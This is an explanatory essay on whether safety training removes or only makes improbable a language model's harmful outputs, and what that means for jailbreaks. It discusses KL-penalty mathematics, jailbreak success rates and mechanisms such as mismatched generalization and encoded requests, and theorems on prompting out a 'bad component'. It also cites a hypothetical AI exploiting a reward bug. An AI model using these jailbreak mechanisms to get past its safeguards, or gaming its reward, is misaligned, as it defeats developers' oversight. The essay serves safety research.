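# Whether safety-trained language models merely find harmful content improbable, and what that means for jailbreaks

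## What a model can say, what it is likely to say, and what training suppresses

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and some of what it learns to write is harmful. They then train it to refuse requests for such material, which makes harmful answers improbable but may or may not remove the model's ability to write them. How much harmful material a determined user can get with a prompt alone depends largely on whether that ability remains.

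### Pretraining, safety training and negative reinforcement

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of real documents, and after each batch gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained on how to behave. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as a predictor of its own training data and a prompt as a condition on the prediction, so the model continues the text as a document containing those words would probably continue. In this sense the prompt is evidence, and the prior is the probability that the model gives to a kind of behaviour before it has any such evidence.

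Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a harmless example of what later training changes. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with a jumble of other facts and stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training (all training after pretraining), answers in two sentences and stops. Both models can supply the fact, but they differ in the kind of text they are likely to produce around it.

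Safety training is the part of post-training that makes a model refuse or avoid harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides into three phases. First, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on good sample answers. Next, they have people compare pairs of answers and train a reward model, a network whose scores predict those choices. Developers usually assume that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, so if A scores 1 point higher than B, the labeller has a 73% chance of preferring A. In the last phase, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

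Making an answer less likely in this way, by giving it low reward or marking it as the rejected answer, is negative reinforcement. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, point out that training includes examples of what not to write only in the final, preference-based phase. On multiple-choice benchmarks, they found that training on correct answers alone did little to lower the probability of plausible wrong ones, while negative examples helped the model identify them. So a developer who wants a model to stop giving some answer has a reason to train against that answer, which means putting it into the training data.

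Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training, and it is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In safety training, the preferred answer would typically be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply.

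### Jailbreaks, and two causes from 2023

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why such prompts exist.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* proposes two reasons that jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can be written so that refusing would be an implausible continuation or would break an instruction. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and encodings than safety training does, so when a request comes in a form that safety training never covered, the model may still understand it and carry it out instead of refusing.

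Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Without any attack, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to about 3% of the requests and Claude to none. With the attacks, at least one method worked for every request on every model. The researchers then tried only their strongest methods on a further 317 requests, and at least one worked for 96% of them on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. These models date from early 2023, so the rates are not evidence about current models.

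The diagnosis has held up better than the numbers, though the evidence for it was somewhat indirect. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models' internals, so they could only show that attacks designed around the two causes worked. They also counted any on-topic reply as a success, accurate or not, so they measured the loss of refusal rather than the quality of the replies, though they remark that the replies often looked accurate. Their results also give a reason to doubt that bigger models would fix the problem, because GPT-4 could follow requests in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode, and so had a weakness that the smaller model lacked.

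### Suppressed content, negative knowledge and absent content

When a model fails to produce some harmful text, the failure can have quite different histories behind it.

Suppression is the familiar case. The base model learned to write harmful content from its pretraining text, and safety training then made that content improbable. The capability is still there, and a user or tester can try to bring it out with a prompt or a little further training. Researchers call this elicitation.

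In another case, the content appeared in training only as something to avoid. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that finds a bug in its developers' code and exploits it to earn reward. The developers don't know how to fix the bug, so they train the model on that example with the lowest possible reward. No pretraining document described the bug. If the model memorises it while learning to avoid it, the model's information about the bug comes from the training meant to prevent its use. Roger calls this negative knowledge.

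The content may also be absent because the model never learned it or has truly lost it. No prompt can then retrieve it, although a capable model might still piece some of it together from other things it learned or from what the user supplies.

In a comment under *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, the forum post that accompanied his paper, Roger distinguished between text a model can already produce but is unlikely to, and text it learns from negative examples. His experiment had shown a small model producing passwords from negative examples slightly more often than chance. A reader asked how this related to a theorem by Wolf and colleagues, according to which a prompt can bring out any behaviour that training leaves with some probability. Roger replied that the theorem concerns something that "already knows how to 'say bad things'" but lacks a high prior on doing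 so. He wrote that it is relevant to jailbreaks but not to the generation of negatively reinforced text.

According to the paper, jailbreaks typically draw out content that is not extremely unlikely under the pretrained model, and that models could produce before any harmlessness training. Jailbreaks therefore probably bypass what fine-tuning taught rather than exploit information that fine-tuning introduced by accident. This seems right for harmful content in general, but whether the base model ever contained a particular dangerous recipe or technique is an empirical question that a two-sentence remark in a comment thread can't settle.

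### What a KL penalty does to the probabilities

For one standard kind of training, "lacks a high prior" has an exact meaning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from what goes wrong without a penalty. If training maximises reward and nothing else, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text and repeats it forever. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. For a prompt x and an answer y, training then tries to maximise

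$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π the new one, r the reward and λ the weight of the penalty (many papers write β for it).

The best solution takes a few lines of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Add a multiplier μ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to the probability of a single answer, and set the result to zero:

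$$r(x,y) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0.$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/λ). Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the same optimum, so the formula covers both methods.

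For example, a starting model might respond to a prompt with a harmful answer 20% of the time and a refusal 80% of the time. If the refusal has a reward of 0 and the harmful answer has a reward of −10λ, the refusal keeps its weight of 0.8, and the harmful answer's weight falls to 0.2 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000009. Dividing by the sum of the two weights gives the harmful answer a probability of about 1 in 88,000.

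No finite penalty, however large, can reduce the probability of a forbidden text to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. Language models meet that condition because their final step (the softmax) assigns every token a probability above zero. Reaching exactly zero requires a different target, such as the hard rule mentioned by Korbak and colleagues, which multiplies the probability of every forbidden text by 0 and keeps the probabilities of all other texts in the same proportion to one another.

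Suppose the original 20% consisted of two harmful answers, a fluent one at 15% and a clumsy one at 5%, and that both carry the same penalty. Both probabilities shrink by the same factor, so the fluent answer remains three times as likely as the clumsy one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for answers of equal reward, whatever the value of λ. At this optimum, a model "only lacks a high prior" on harmful content in the precise sense that equally penalised harmful answers become much less likely but keep their relative probabilities.

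The small probability that a harmful answer keeps after training isn't enough to explain jailbreaks, however. With λ at 0.1, the value Roger used for DPO, a penalty of 10λ is a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to labellers choosing the refusal only 73% of the time. If they chose it 99% of the time, the gap would be about 46λ and the harmful answer's probability would fall to roughly 3 in 10²¹, too low for anyone to get that answer by repeating the same request.

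The user has to change the prompt, and a new prompt can change either factor in the formula. It can raise the starting model's probability of the harmful answer. If that rises from 20% to 99% while the penalty of 10λ still applies, the trained probability rises from 1 in 88,000 to about 1 in 220. Or the penalty may not apply to the new prompt, in which case the harmful answer returns to its full starting probability. The first case corresponds fairly well to competing objectives, and the second to mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives partly to the KL term in OpenAI's training objective for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, because keeping a model close to its base during training involves a trade-off between safety and the base model's habits.

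The formula has no term for negative knowledge, which is what a model learns from low-reward examples. For instance, a random eight-digit code might occur only in the examples with the lowest reward. The starting model gives the code a probability of 1 in 100 million, and removing the penalty entirely would only restore that probability. A model that produces the code noticeably more often must have learned it from those examples.

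### Where the formula stops

The formula describes an ideal optimum on the prompts used in training. Its starting point, π₀, is usually the model after fine-tuning on sample answers, as Rafailov and colleagues specify, so some refusals may already be built into it. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. In that case, training finds an approximation, which can be bad in ways that matter for safety.

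Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that direct preference optimization (DPO) can make preferred answers less likely. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and that gap can widen while both become less likely. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell on average from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, while words such as "No" and "Never" became more likely. They then used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on a standard test set dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute this to preferred and rejected answers that have very similar internal representations, so that making the rejected answer less likely also makes the preferred one less likely. Removing the pairs whose answers were most similar from the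 training data prevented the drop in refusals.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related problem, the "squeezing effect". When a rejected answer is already very improbable, pushing it down further teaches the model little about preferences and can shift probability among the other answers destructively. By contrast, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that penalising wrong answers in mathematical and other reasoning tasks moved probability towards other plausible candidates that the model already favoured, which is close to what the formula predicts.

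Some current training also departs from the formula's premise. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at length, omits the KL term because such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the term for stability but periodically resets the reference model. If each stage reached its optimum under the same reward, the penalties on the harmful answer would add up. Two rounds at 10λ would reduce its probability in the example to about 1 in 1.9 billion, which is still not zero. Both recipes are meant to improve reasoning rather than refusal, so they show that the formula doesn't cover all current training, but not that it no longer applies to safety training.

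Reinforcement learning may keep a model near its starting point even without much help from a penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. Among the many solutions to a task, reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tended towards those closest in KL divergence to the original model, and it preserved earlier capabilities better. Supervised fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far away. By analogy, safety training that uses reinforcement learning would probably leave harmful knowledge largely in place, but the paper studied ordinary skills, so the analogy needs testing.

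A larger gap is that the objective averages reward over the prompts developers chose and places no direct constraint on others. The model's behaviour on those depends on how it generalizes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO into a part that raises the probability of preferred answers and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The lowering part had no clear shaping effect within the training distribution, but later in training it shaped behaviour outside that distribution, where most jailbreaks fall.

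The formula also doesn't describe what gradient descent stores in the weights. Two models could give exactly the same probabilities on every training prompt even if training taught one to refuse while leaving its harmful capability intact, and damaged or removed that capability in the other. Counting refusals on familiar prompts won't tell them apart.

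## A theorem that any behaviour left with some probability can be prompted

A theorem that first circulated in 2023 is the best-known argument that a user can always bring out behaviour that training has only made improbable. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt of a few sentences can make a model behave almost exactly like its worst-behaved part, however small that part is. The proof is short, and most of the disagreement is about its assumptions.

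### A model as a mixture of two writers

In their Behavior Expectation Bounds framework, Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a true score for a behaviour such as politeness, from −1 (very rude) to +1 (very polite). They define a model's behaviour as the average score of the next sentence it would write. A well-trained assistant with no prompt averages close to +1, and the theorem concerns how far a prompt can lower that average.

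They treat the model as a blend. Pretraining text comes from many sources, some courteous and some vile, so one can write the model's probability for a text as a weighted sum of the probabilities that different kinds of source would give it. Sorting the sources into two groups gives

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s),$$

where s is a stretch of text, P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the bad component's weight before any prompt. So α is the prior on bad behaviour, and in these terms safety training makes α small.

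The sum applies to whole texts. It does not mean that the model picks a component afresh for each sentence. One component writes everything, and someone who has seen only the opening has to infer which. A person reading an anonymous letter does much the same, since each rude sentence makes it likelier that a rude person wrote the rest. After a prompt s, the odds that the bad component is writing are

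$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that the bad component would write 1,000 times as readily as the good one therefore raises the odds 1,000-fold.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- Every sentence has a definite score for the behaviour in question.
- The model is a mixture of the kind just described, with α above zero.
- The bad component stays bad. After every possible prompt, including a perfectly benign one, its next sentence has an average score of at most γ, which is a negative number.
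- The components stay distinguishable. However many sentences the bad component has already written, its next one supplies, on average, more than β units of evidence that the bad component is the writer.

The evidence from a sentence is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the bad component to its probability under the good one. The average evidence is a KL divergence, and β (the distinguishability) is a lower limit on it. A sentence with β units of evidence multiplies the odds of the bad component against the good one by e^β.

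### How long a prompt is long enough

Given these assumptions, for any positive ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences are enough. The logarithms are natural ones, and ε sets how close the model's behaviour must come to the bad component's.

The proof has two steps. Suppose the bad component writes n sentences. By the distinguishability assumption, the total evidence averages more than βn, and since some sequence must do at least as well as the average, there is a prompt that multiplies the odds by more than e^(βn). Wolf and colleagues then show that the gap between the whole model's average score and the bad component's is at most

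$$2\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}.$$

If the prompt is so untypical of the good component that P₊(s)/P₋(s) falls below αε/4, the gap is smaller than ε. Solving for n gives the formula. (Dividing by 2 instead of 4 would have been enough, so the bound is slightly generous.)

Suppose log 1/α is 30, so the bad component's weight is about 1 in 10.7 trillion, and suppose β is 10 and ε is 0.01. The three terms in the bracket are then 30, 4.6 and 1.4, so the sufficient length is 36/10, or 3.6 sentences. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Those odds are 1 to 10.7 trillion at the start, 1 to 485 million after one sentence, 1 to 22,000 after two, even after three, and 22,000 to 1 after four.

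Squaring the weight α, to about 1 in 10²⁶, doubles log 1/α to 60 and raises the sufficient length to 6.6 sentences. Safety training that made the bad component ten trillion times rarer would therefore lengthen the sufficient prompt by three sentences. The most useful thing in the theorem is that the prior enters the formula only through its logarithm, while each sentence multiplies the evidence.

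The proof is arithmetic on odds and gives no method for writing such a prompt. It shows that a suitable sequence exists among those the bad component might write, but Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to that component in a real model. A somewhat stronger extension in their appendix shows that most sufficiently long texts by the bad component will work if the evidence doesn't vary too much from one sample to another.

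The formula is also only an upper bound on the prompt length an attacker needs. The theorem leaves open that a much shorter prompt works at every value of α, as Wolf and colleagues recognise in one part of the paper. It therefore does not establish the "silver lining" they offer elsewhere, that a better-aligned model requires a longer prompt, so that limits on prompt length might serve as a guardrail.

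The same reasoning covers some common safeguards. Developers often place a fixed instruction before the user's text. In the mixture picture, that instruction is evidence for the good component, and the user's text has to outweigh it. With a few more assumptions, such as a limit on how much evidence each well-behaved sentence supplies, the prompt length that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies are also evidence for the good component, so the user has to write more. If a developer instead samples n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the sufficient prompt length increases by (log n)/β sentences. With β at 10, choosing the best of 100 replies adds less than half a sentence.

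If the two components become harder to tell apart as the text goes on, a weaker version of the result still holds. Wolf and colleagues allow the evidence per sentence to shrink towards zero as a power of the prompt's length. If it shrinks as one over the square root of the length, the total evidence still grows without limit, but doubling log 1/α roughly quadruples the prompt length that suffices.

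### What the Llama 2 measurements found

Nobody can separate a real model into P₋ and P₊, so Wolf and colleagues built stand-ins. For the bad component, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model that Meta released in 2023, on statements expressing an undesirable attitude. They report detailed results for two traits from an existing set of test statements, labelled "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration".

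To estimate β, the researchers used the unmodified chat model as the good component. They had the bad copy write prompts of increasing length and measured how far its continuations diverged from what the chat model would have written. For agreeableness, the divergence stayed above about 20 units per sentence, which they took as β. For anti-immigration, β was about half that.

The researchers also tested whether a prompt makes the chat model resemble the bad copy, with the chat model standing for the whole mixture. If the theory holds, the divergence between the two models should start near log 1/α and fall by about β with each sentence. It fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences, and the fitted value of (log 1/α)/β was 3. The researchers give possible ranges of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β, based on their experiments on the Llama models.

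They then had the bad copy write ten prompts of at least ten sentences, sampled 32 replies from the chat model after each sentence, and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each reply was good or bad. After one sentence, every reply was good. The chat model lost its alignment at about the prompt length that the fit predicted, although it gave some bad replies and some in which it tried to avoid the behaviour. An aligning instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

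The agreement with theory is encouraging, but the estimate of α comes from the divergence between two models with no prompt, which equals log 1/α only if P₋ and P₊ never write the same text. With a fine-tuned copy in place of P₋, any difference in style also adds to the divergence, so the estimate doesn't measure how often the chat model misbehaves.

An appendix reports that the chat model remained well behaved however long the prompt became when Wolf and colleagues measured β, but behaved badly when they tested for convergence. They had trained the bad copies on statements joined in two formats, and for the β measurement they chose the format that the chat model could resist, since it had to serve as the good component. If the chat model contained a component like that bad copy, with a weight of e⁻³⁰ and 20 units of evidence per sentence, two sentences should have been enough to bring it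 out. Either the component's weight was far below the fitted values, or the chat model doesn't update on bad sentences in the way that the theorem assumes. The large effect of the prompt's format looks more like the mismatched generalization described by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, in which safety training fails to cover some forms of input, than like a steady accumulation of evidence about character.

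### Does safety training make bad behaviour easier to bring out?

Wolf and colleagues repeated the convergence test on Llama 2 13B, the pretrained model from which Meta made the chat version. Its fitted β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback both lowers α and raises β, so that bad behaviour becomes rarer but each bad sentence in the prompt shifts the model further towards it.

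The two changes could cancel. In an invented example, safety training raises log 1/α from 6 to 30, which cuts the bad component's weight from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 10.7 trillion, and raises β from 2 to 10. The number of sentences needed to bring the odds to even is 3 both before training (6/2) and after it (30/10). Once the terms for ε = 0.01 are added, the safety-trained model does worse, because its sufficient length is 3.6 sentences and the pretrained model's is 6.0.

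Training could plausibly raise β. In ordinary writing, decent and unpleasant authors write mostly the same sentences, so a single sentence is weak evidence of who is writing. If training makes the good component avoid a certain kind of sentence almost completely, a sentence of that kind becomes very strong evidence that the other component is writing.

This resembles the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Roger's *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* defines it as the hypothesis that language models are more likely to break rules they have learned to follow. Wolf and colleagues cite Nardo's 2023 forum post, which set out the idea, and take from it the picture of a model as a superposition of characters. Their conjecture is narrower than the effect as Roger defines it. They propose that training makes an unprompted model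 less likely to break the rule, but easier to shift towards breaking it once the prompt contains evidence of rule-breaking. Roger says his own experiment provides no evidence for the Waluigi effect.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin, and Wolf and colleagues leave it open. They tested only two traits in one pair of models. The bad copies for the two models also used different formats, so safety training wasn't the only difference in the comparison. The fitting method may also understate β for a pretrained model. If the bad component already has a fair amount of weight, the divergence starts low and can't fall steeply for long. Judging by the replies, the pretrained model was easier to prompt into bad behaviour. It produced bad text after a single sentence, when the chat model still produced none.

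### How much the mixture assumption contributes

In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues claim the result, within their framework, for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". The theorem requires much more than a probability above zero, although the phrase can easily be read that way. Language models give every sentence a probability above zero, so on that reading the theorem would cover every sentence.

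The theorem requires a component that stays bad, so it doesn't apply to every model that sometimes behaves badly. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence 1% of the time and a good one 99% of the time, whatever comes before. No prompt of any length changes those probabilities, even if bad sentences are very easy to tell from good ones. If the model contained an always-bad component of weight α, it would write ten bad sentences in a row with a probability of at least α. The actual probability is 1 in 10²⁰, and each further bad sentence makes the run another 100 times less likely. The probability eventually falls below any α above zero, so the model can't contain such a component.

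Real models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and such a limit does make it possible to separate an always-bad component from this model. If the limit is N sentences, the component has a weight of 0.01 to the power N. Each bad sentence then supplies about log 100 units of evidence, so the formula gives a sufficient prompt length of slightly more than N sentences, which exceeds the limit.

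The theorem assumes that whether a bad writer produced the text is fixed for the whole text but hidden from the model, which infers it from the prompt and continues accordingly. A model may instead learn to disregard parts of a prompt. It may also have learned that speakers change within a text, as when a villain speaks in a novel and a nurse answers, so that however many lines the villain has had, the next may still be the nurse's. A chat model has a particular reason to treat text this way, because the user's words and its own come from different parties, whereas in the theorem a bad sentence is the same evidence whoever wrote it.

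Wolf and colleagues offer some evidence that models distinguish good from bad in the way the theorem requires. They trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of statements in LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Across 100 behaviours, it separated desirable statements from undesirable ones with an average accuracy of about 95%. This suggests that the distinction exists inside the network, but it doesn't show that the network keeps producing text from one character. A model that reliably refused bad requests would also need to make this distinction.

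A commenter under Roger's post suspected that the theorem was false and linked to an attempted counterexample, which isolates the requirement that the bad component stay bad. In the example, a model writes sentence A 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it writes C if there is no preceding text and B if there is any, and only C is bad. No prompt can make this model write C, since any prompt rules C out. Yet the model seems to split into a component that always writes A and another that opens with C, and these two are as distinguishable as components can be.

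The counterexample fails because the definition requires the bad component's average score to be at most γ after every prompt, and the second component here writes only harmless Bs once any text precedes it. Its author had read the definition as requiring bad behaviour after at least one prompt, and withdrew the counterexample after another reader pointed out the mistake. The theorem stands, but the correct reading makes it less surprising, because assuming a component that behaves badly on average after every prompt already assumes most of the conclusion.

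Roger himself made a similar objection in the comments, where he called the paper "mostly misleading". He said it starts with a model that has a 99% chance of being friendly and a 1% chance of being malicious, and assumes that a long enough prompt can distinguish the two. Given that, he found it fairly obvious that a long enough prompt would make the model say bad things. He liked the paper mainly as a formal version of "simulators", the pseudonymous writer Janus's idea that a language model imitates whatever process might have produced the text so far. He noted that the paper assumes this idea rather than proving it.

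Both criticisms seem right about what the theorem establishes. It gives no independent reason to believe that a safety-trained model contains a persistent bad character. But it matters to the many people who think of language models as inferring a character from the text so far. On their view, making the bad character rarer is a weak defence, even when the reduction is enormous, because the sufficient prompt length grows only logarithmically as the character's weight shrinks. To raise that length to 1,000 sentences with β at 10, a developer would have to reduce the weight to about 1 in 10⁴³⁴⁰. It would be more promising to target the mixture assumption directly, by training a model so that bad sentences in a prompt stop counting as evidence about its own character.

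### A theorem without a persistent bad character

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They divide a prompt into a concept (the information it asks about) and a query (the wording around it). In a request for a cake recipe, the concept is the tutorial on making a cake, and "Tell me how to" is part of the query. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. Su and colleagues treat the output as a whole passage, whereas Wolf and colleagues score a single sentence.

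The first result concerns pretraining. A model's expected error on prompts with harmful concepts is at most the bound on its overall error divided by the share of such prompts among all the prompts behind the training text. If the overall bound is 0.001 and harmful concepts make up 1% of the prompts, the error on harmful ones is at most 0.1 on a scale that ends at 1, so the model imitates harmful text fairly well. If the share is 1 in 10,000, the limit is 10, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The guarantee therefore covers harmful material that is reasonably common in the corpus, but not a rare technique that appears in a handful of documents.

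The theorem on jailbreaks adds two main assumptions. One is that safety training doesn't eliminate the harmful passages that the model learned in pretraining, for which Su and colleagues cite experiments that drew such passages out of trained models just by changing how the program samples tokens. The other is that by rewording the query an attacker can move the model's output distribution a certain distance towards harmful replies. Call this distance ρ. An attack succeeds if the total probability of harmful replies reaches a threshold p, which may be quite low because the attacker can ask repeatedly. The probability that a suitable prompt exists is then at least

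$$1 - g\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(a + \rho\sqrt{n-1}\right)\right).$$

Here n is the number of different replies the model might give, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity a increases with the number of harmful replies among the n. The quantity g measures how heavily training concentrates models in the region from which the attacker can't move them into harmful territory. It would be at most 1 if training spread models evenly over all output distributions. The probability is over the models that training might produce, not over attempts at a prompt.

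Some invented numbers show how the guarantee weakens as g grows. Suppose there are 1,001 possible replies, 11 of them harmful, with a threshold of 1%, which makes a equal to zero, and let ρ be 0.05. If g is 1, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 94%. If g is 10, the lower limit drops to 43%. If g is 20, the expression is negative and guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues title the result "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it holds only if training hasn't concentrated models strongly enough in the safest region, and safety training is meant to concentrate them there. They argue that such strong concentration is unrealistic because harmful replies can take so many forms that no hand-made set of safe ones can match them in number. But that argument is about the number of possible replies, and a model can put nearly all its probability on a few of them.

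Wolf and colleagues derive the power of a prompt from the mixture, whereas Su and colleagues assume it, as a parameter ρ. Su and colleagues' theorem doesn't require a character that stays bad, so the objections about villains and nurses don't apply to it. But because it assumes the prompt's power, it can't explain why rewording a request should move a model towards harm, or by how much.

The KL penalty keeps a safety-trained model close to a reference model that still gives harmful replies. For harmful prompts, the paper therefore proposes comparing the trained model with the reference model's response to a safer version of the prompt. When this change was tested with direct preference optimization, the attack success rate on the HarmBench test set, averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of attack, was 37.0%, against 42.0% with the ordinary method. On 100 prompts from another set, AdvBench,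 it was 20.9% against 28.4%. Helpfulness scores dropped slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. The improvement fits the paper's diagnosis that the reference model matters, but most of the vulnerability remained.

### Whether the theorems prove that jailbreaks are unfixable

People still cite the Wolf theorem as an impossibility proof. The 2026 forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* treats jailbreaks as a sign that training has not given a model the objectives its developers intended. In the discussion that followed, one reader cited the theorem as solid mathematical proof that developers can make jailbreaking harder but can never fix it. The reader also claimed that a prompt can raise the probability of any possible behaviour arbitrarily close to certainty, but retracted this claim after rereading the Wolf paper.

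The retraction was correct. A prompt brings the model close to its bad component, but that component may behave well some of the time. If it writes bad sentences 70% of the time and good ones 30%, its average score is −0.4, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a worse score than that. The same discussion also contains the opposite mistake, that the theorem only shows how to make a model repeat something it has already said. The theorem concerns a type of behaviour, so the sentence that follows the prompt can be entirely new.

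Even with that correction, the theorem does not show that nobody can fix jailbreaks. Wolf and colleagues encourage that claim when they write in their discussion that an adversarial prompt can reverse any realistic alignment process on a model with fixed weights, but their proof covers only models that are mixtures of the required kind. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) builds on a similar mixture and also assumes that safety training leaves the harmful mode with a prior probability above zero.

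Even for a true mixture, the existence of a successful prompt doesn't determine how hard it is to find. Every password-protected account has an input that opens it, but the account is protected because finding that input would take too long. Wolf and colleagues found their prompts by fine-tuning a copy of the model under attack, which requires its weights. In practice, jailbreaks have often been easy to find without the weights, so the comparison with passwords isn't reassuring. But that ease is an empirical fact about particular models and doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also covers only the model, and a developer can add a separate program that blocks some prompts or replies. The theorem doesn't establish whether an attacker can get past both the model and the program.

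The theorem is about behaviour and has no term for knowledge, which matters for the dispute over what safety training leaves behind. The traits in the Llama experiments were attitudes that any fluent model can express. Even a prompt that brings out the bad component completely can elicit only what that component is able to write.

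## Measuring whether safety training lowers the prior or the knowledge

If safety training has made harmful behaviour rare but left the ability intact, a long enough prompt should bring the behaviour back at full strength. If training also damaged the ability, the behaviour should come back weaker or not at all. Researchers have looked for this difference by tracking how a model's behaviour changes as the prompt includes more examples, and by grading the answers models give after a jailbreak overcomes a refusal.

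### A curve with separate terms for prior and knowledge

If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations, a language model will usually translate the next word on the list. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. More examples generally make the right continuation more probable.

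Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for this curve from Bayes' rule. In the simplest case, the text may call for the behaviour of interest or for some alternative, and three numbers describe the model:

- α is the prior on the behaviour, like the bad component's weight in Wolf and colleagues' mixture.
- p_own is the probability of a correct example of the behaviour when the model treats the text as calling for that behaviour. It stands for what the model knows.
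- p_other is the probability of the same example when the model treats the text as calling for the alternative.

Each example in the prompt multiplies the behaviour's weight by p_own and the alternative's weight by p_other. After n examples the weights are therefore α·p_own^n and (1 − α)·p_other^n, and the probability of another correct example is the average of p_own and p_other under those weights. Real examples vary in length and in how much they reveal, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by a fitted number K, which they call the efficiency. The result is

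$$P(n) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{own}}^{Kn+1} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{other}}^{Kn+1}}{\alpha\, p_{\text{own}}^{Kn} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{other}}^{Kn}}.$$

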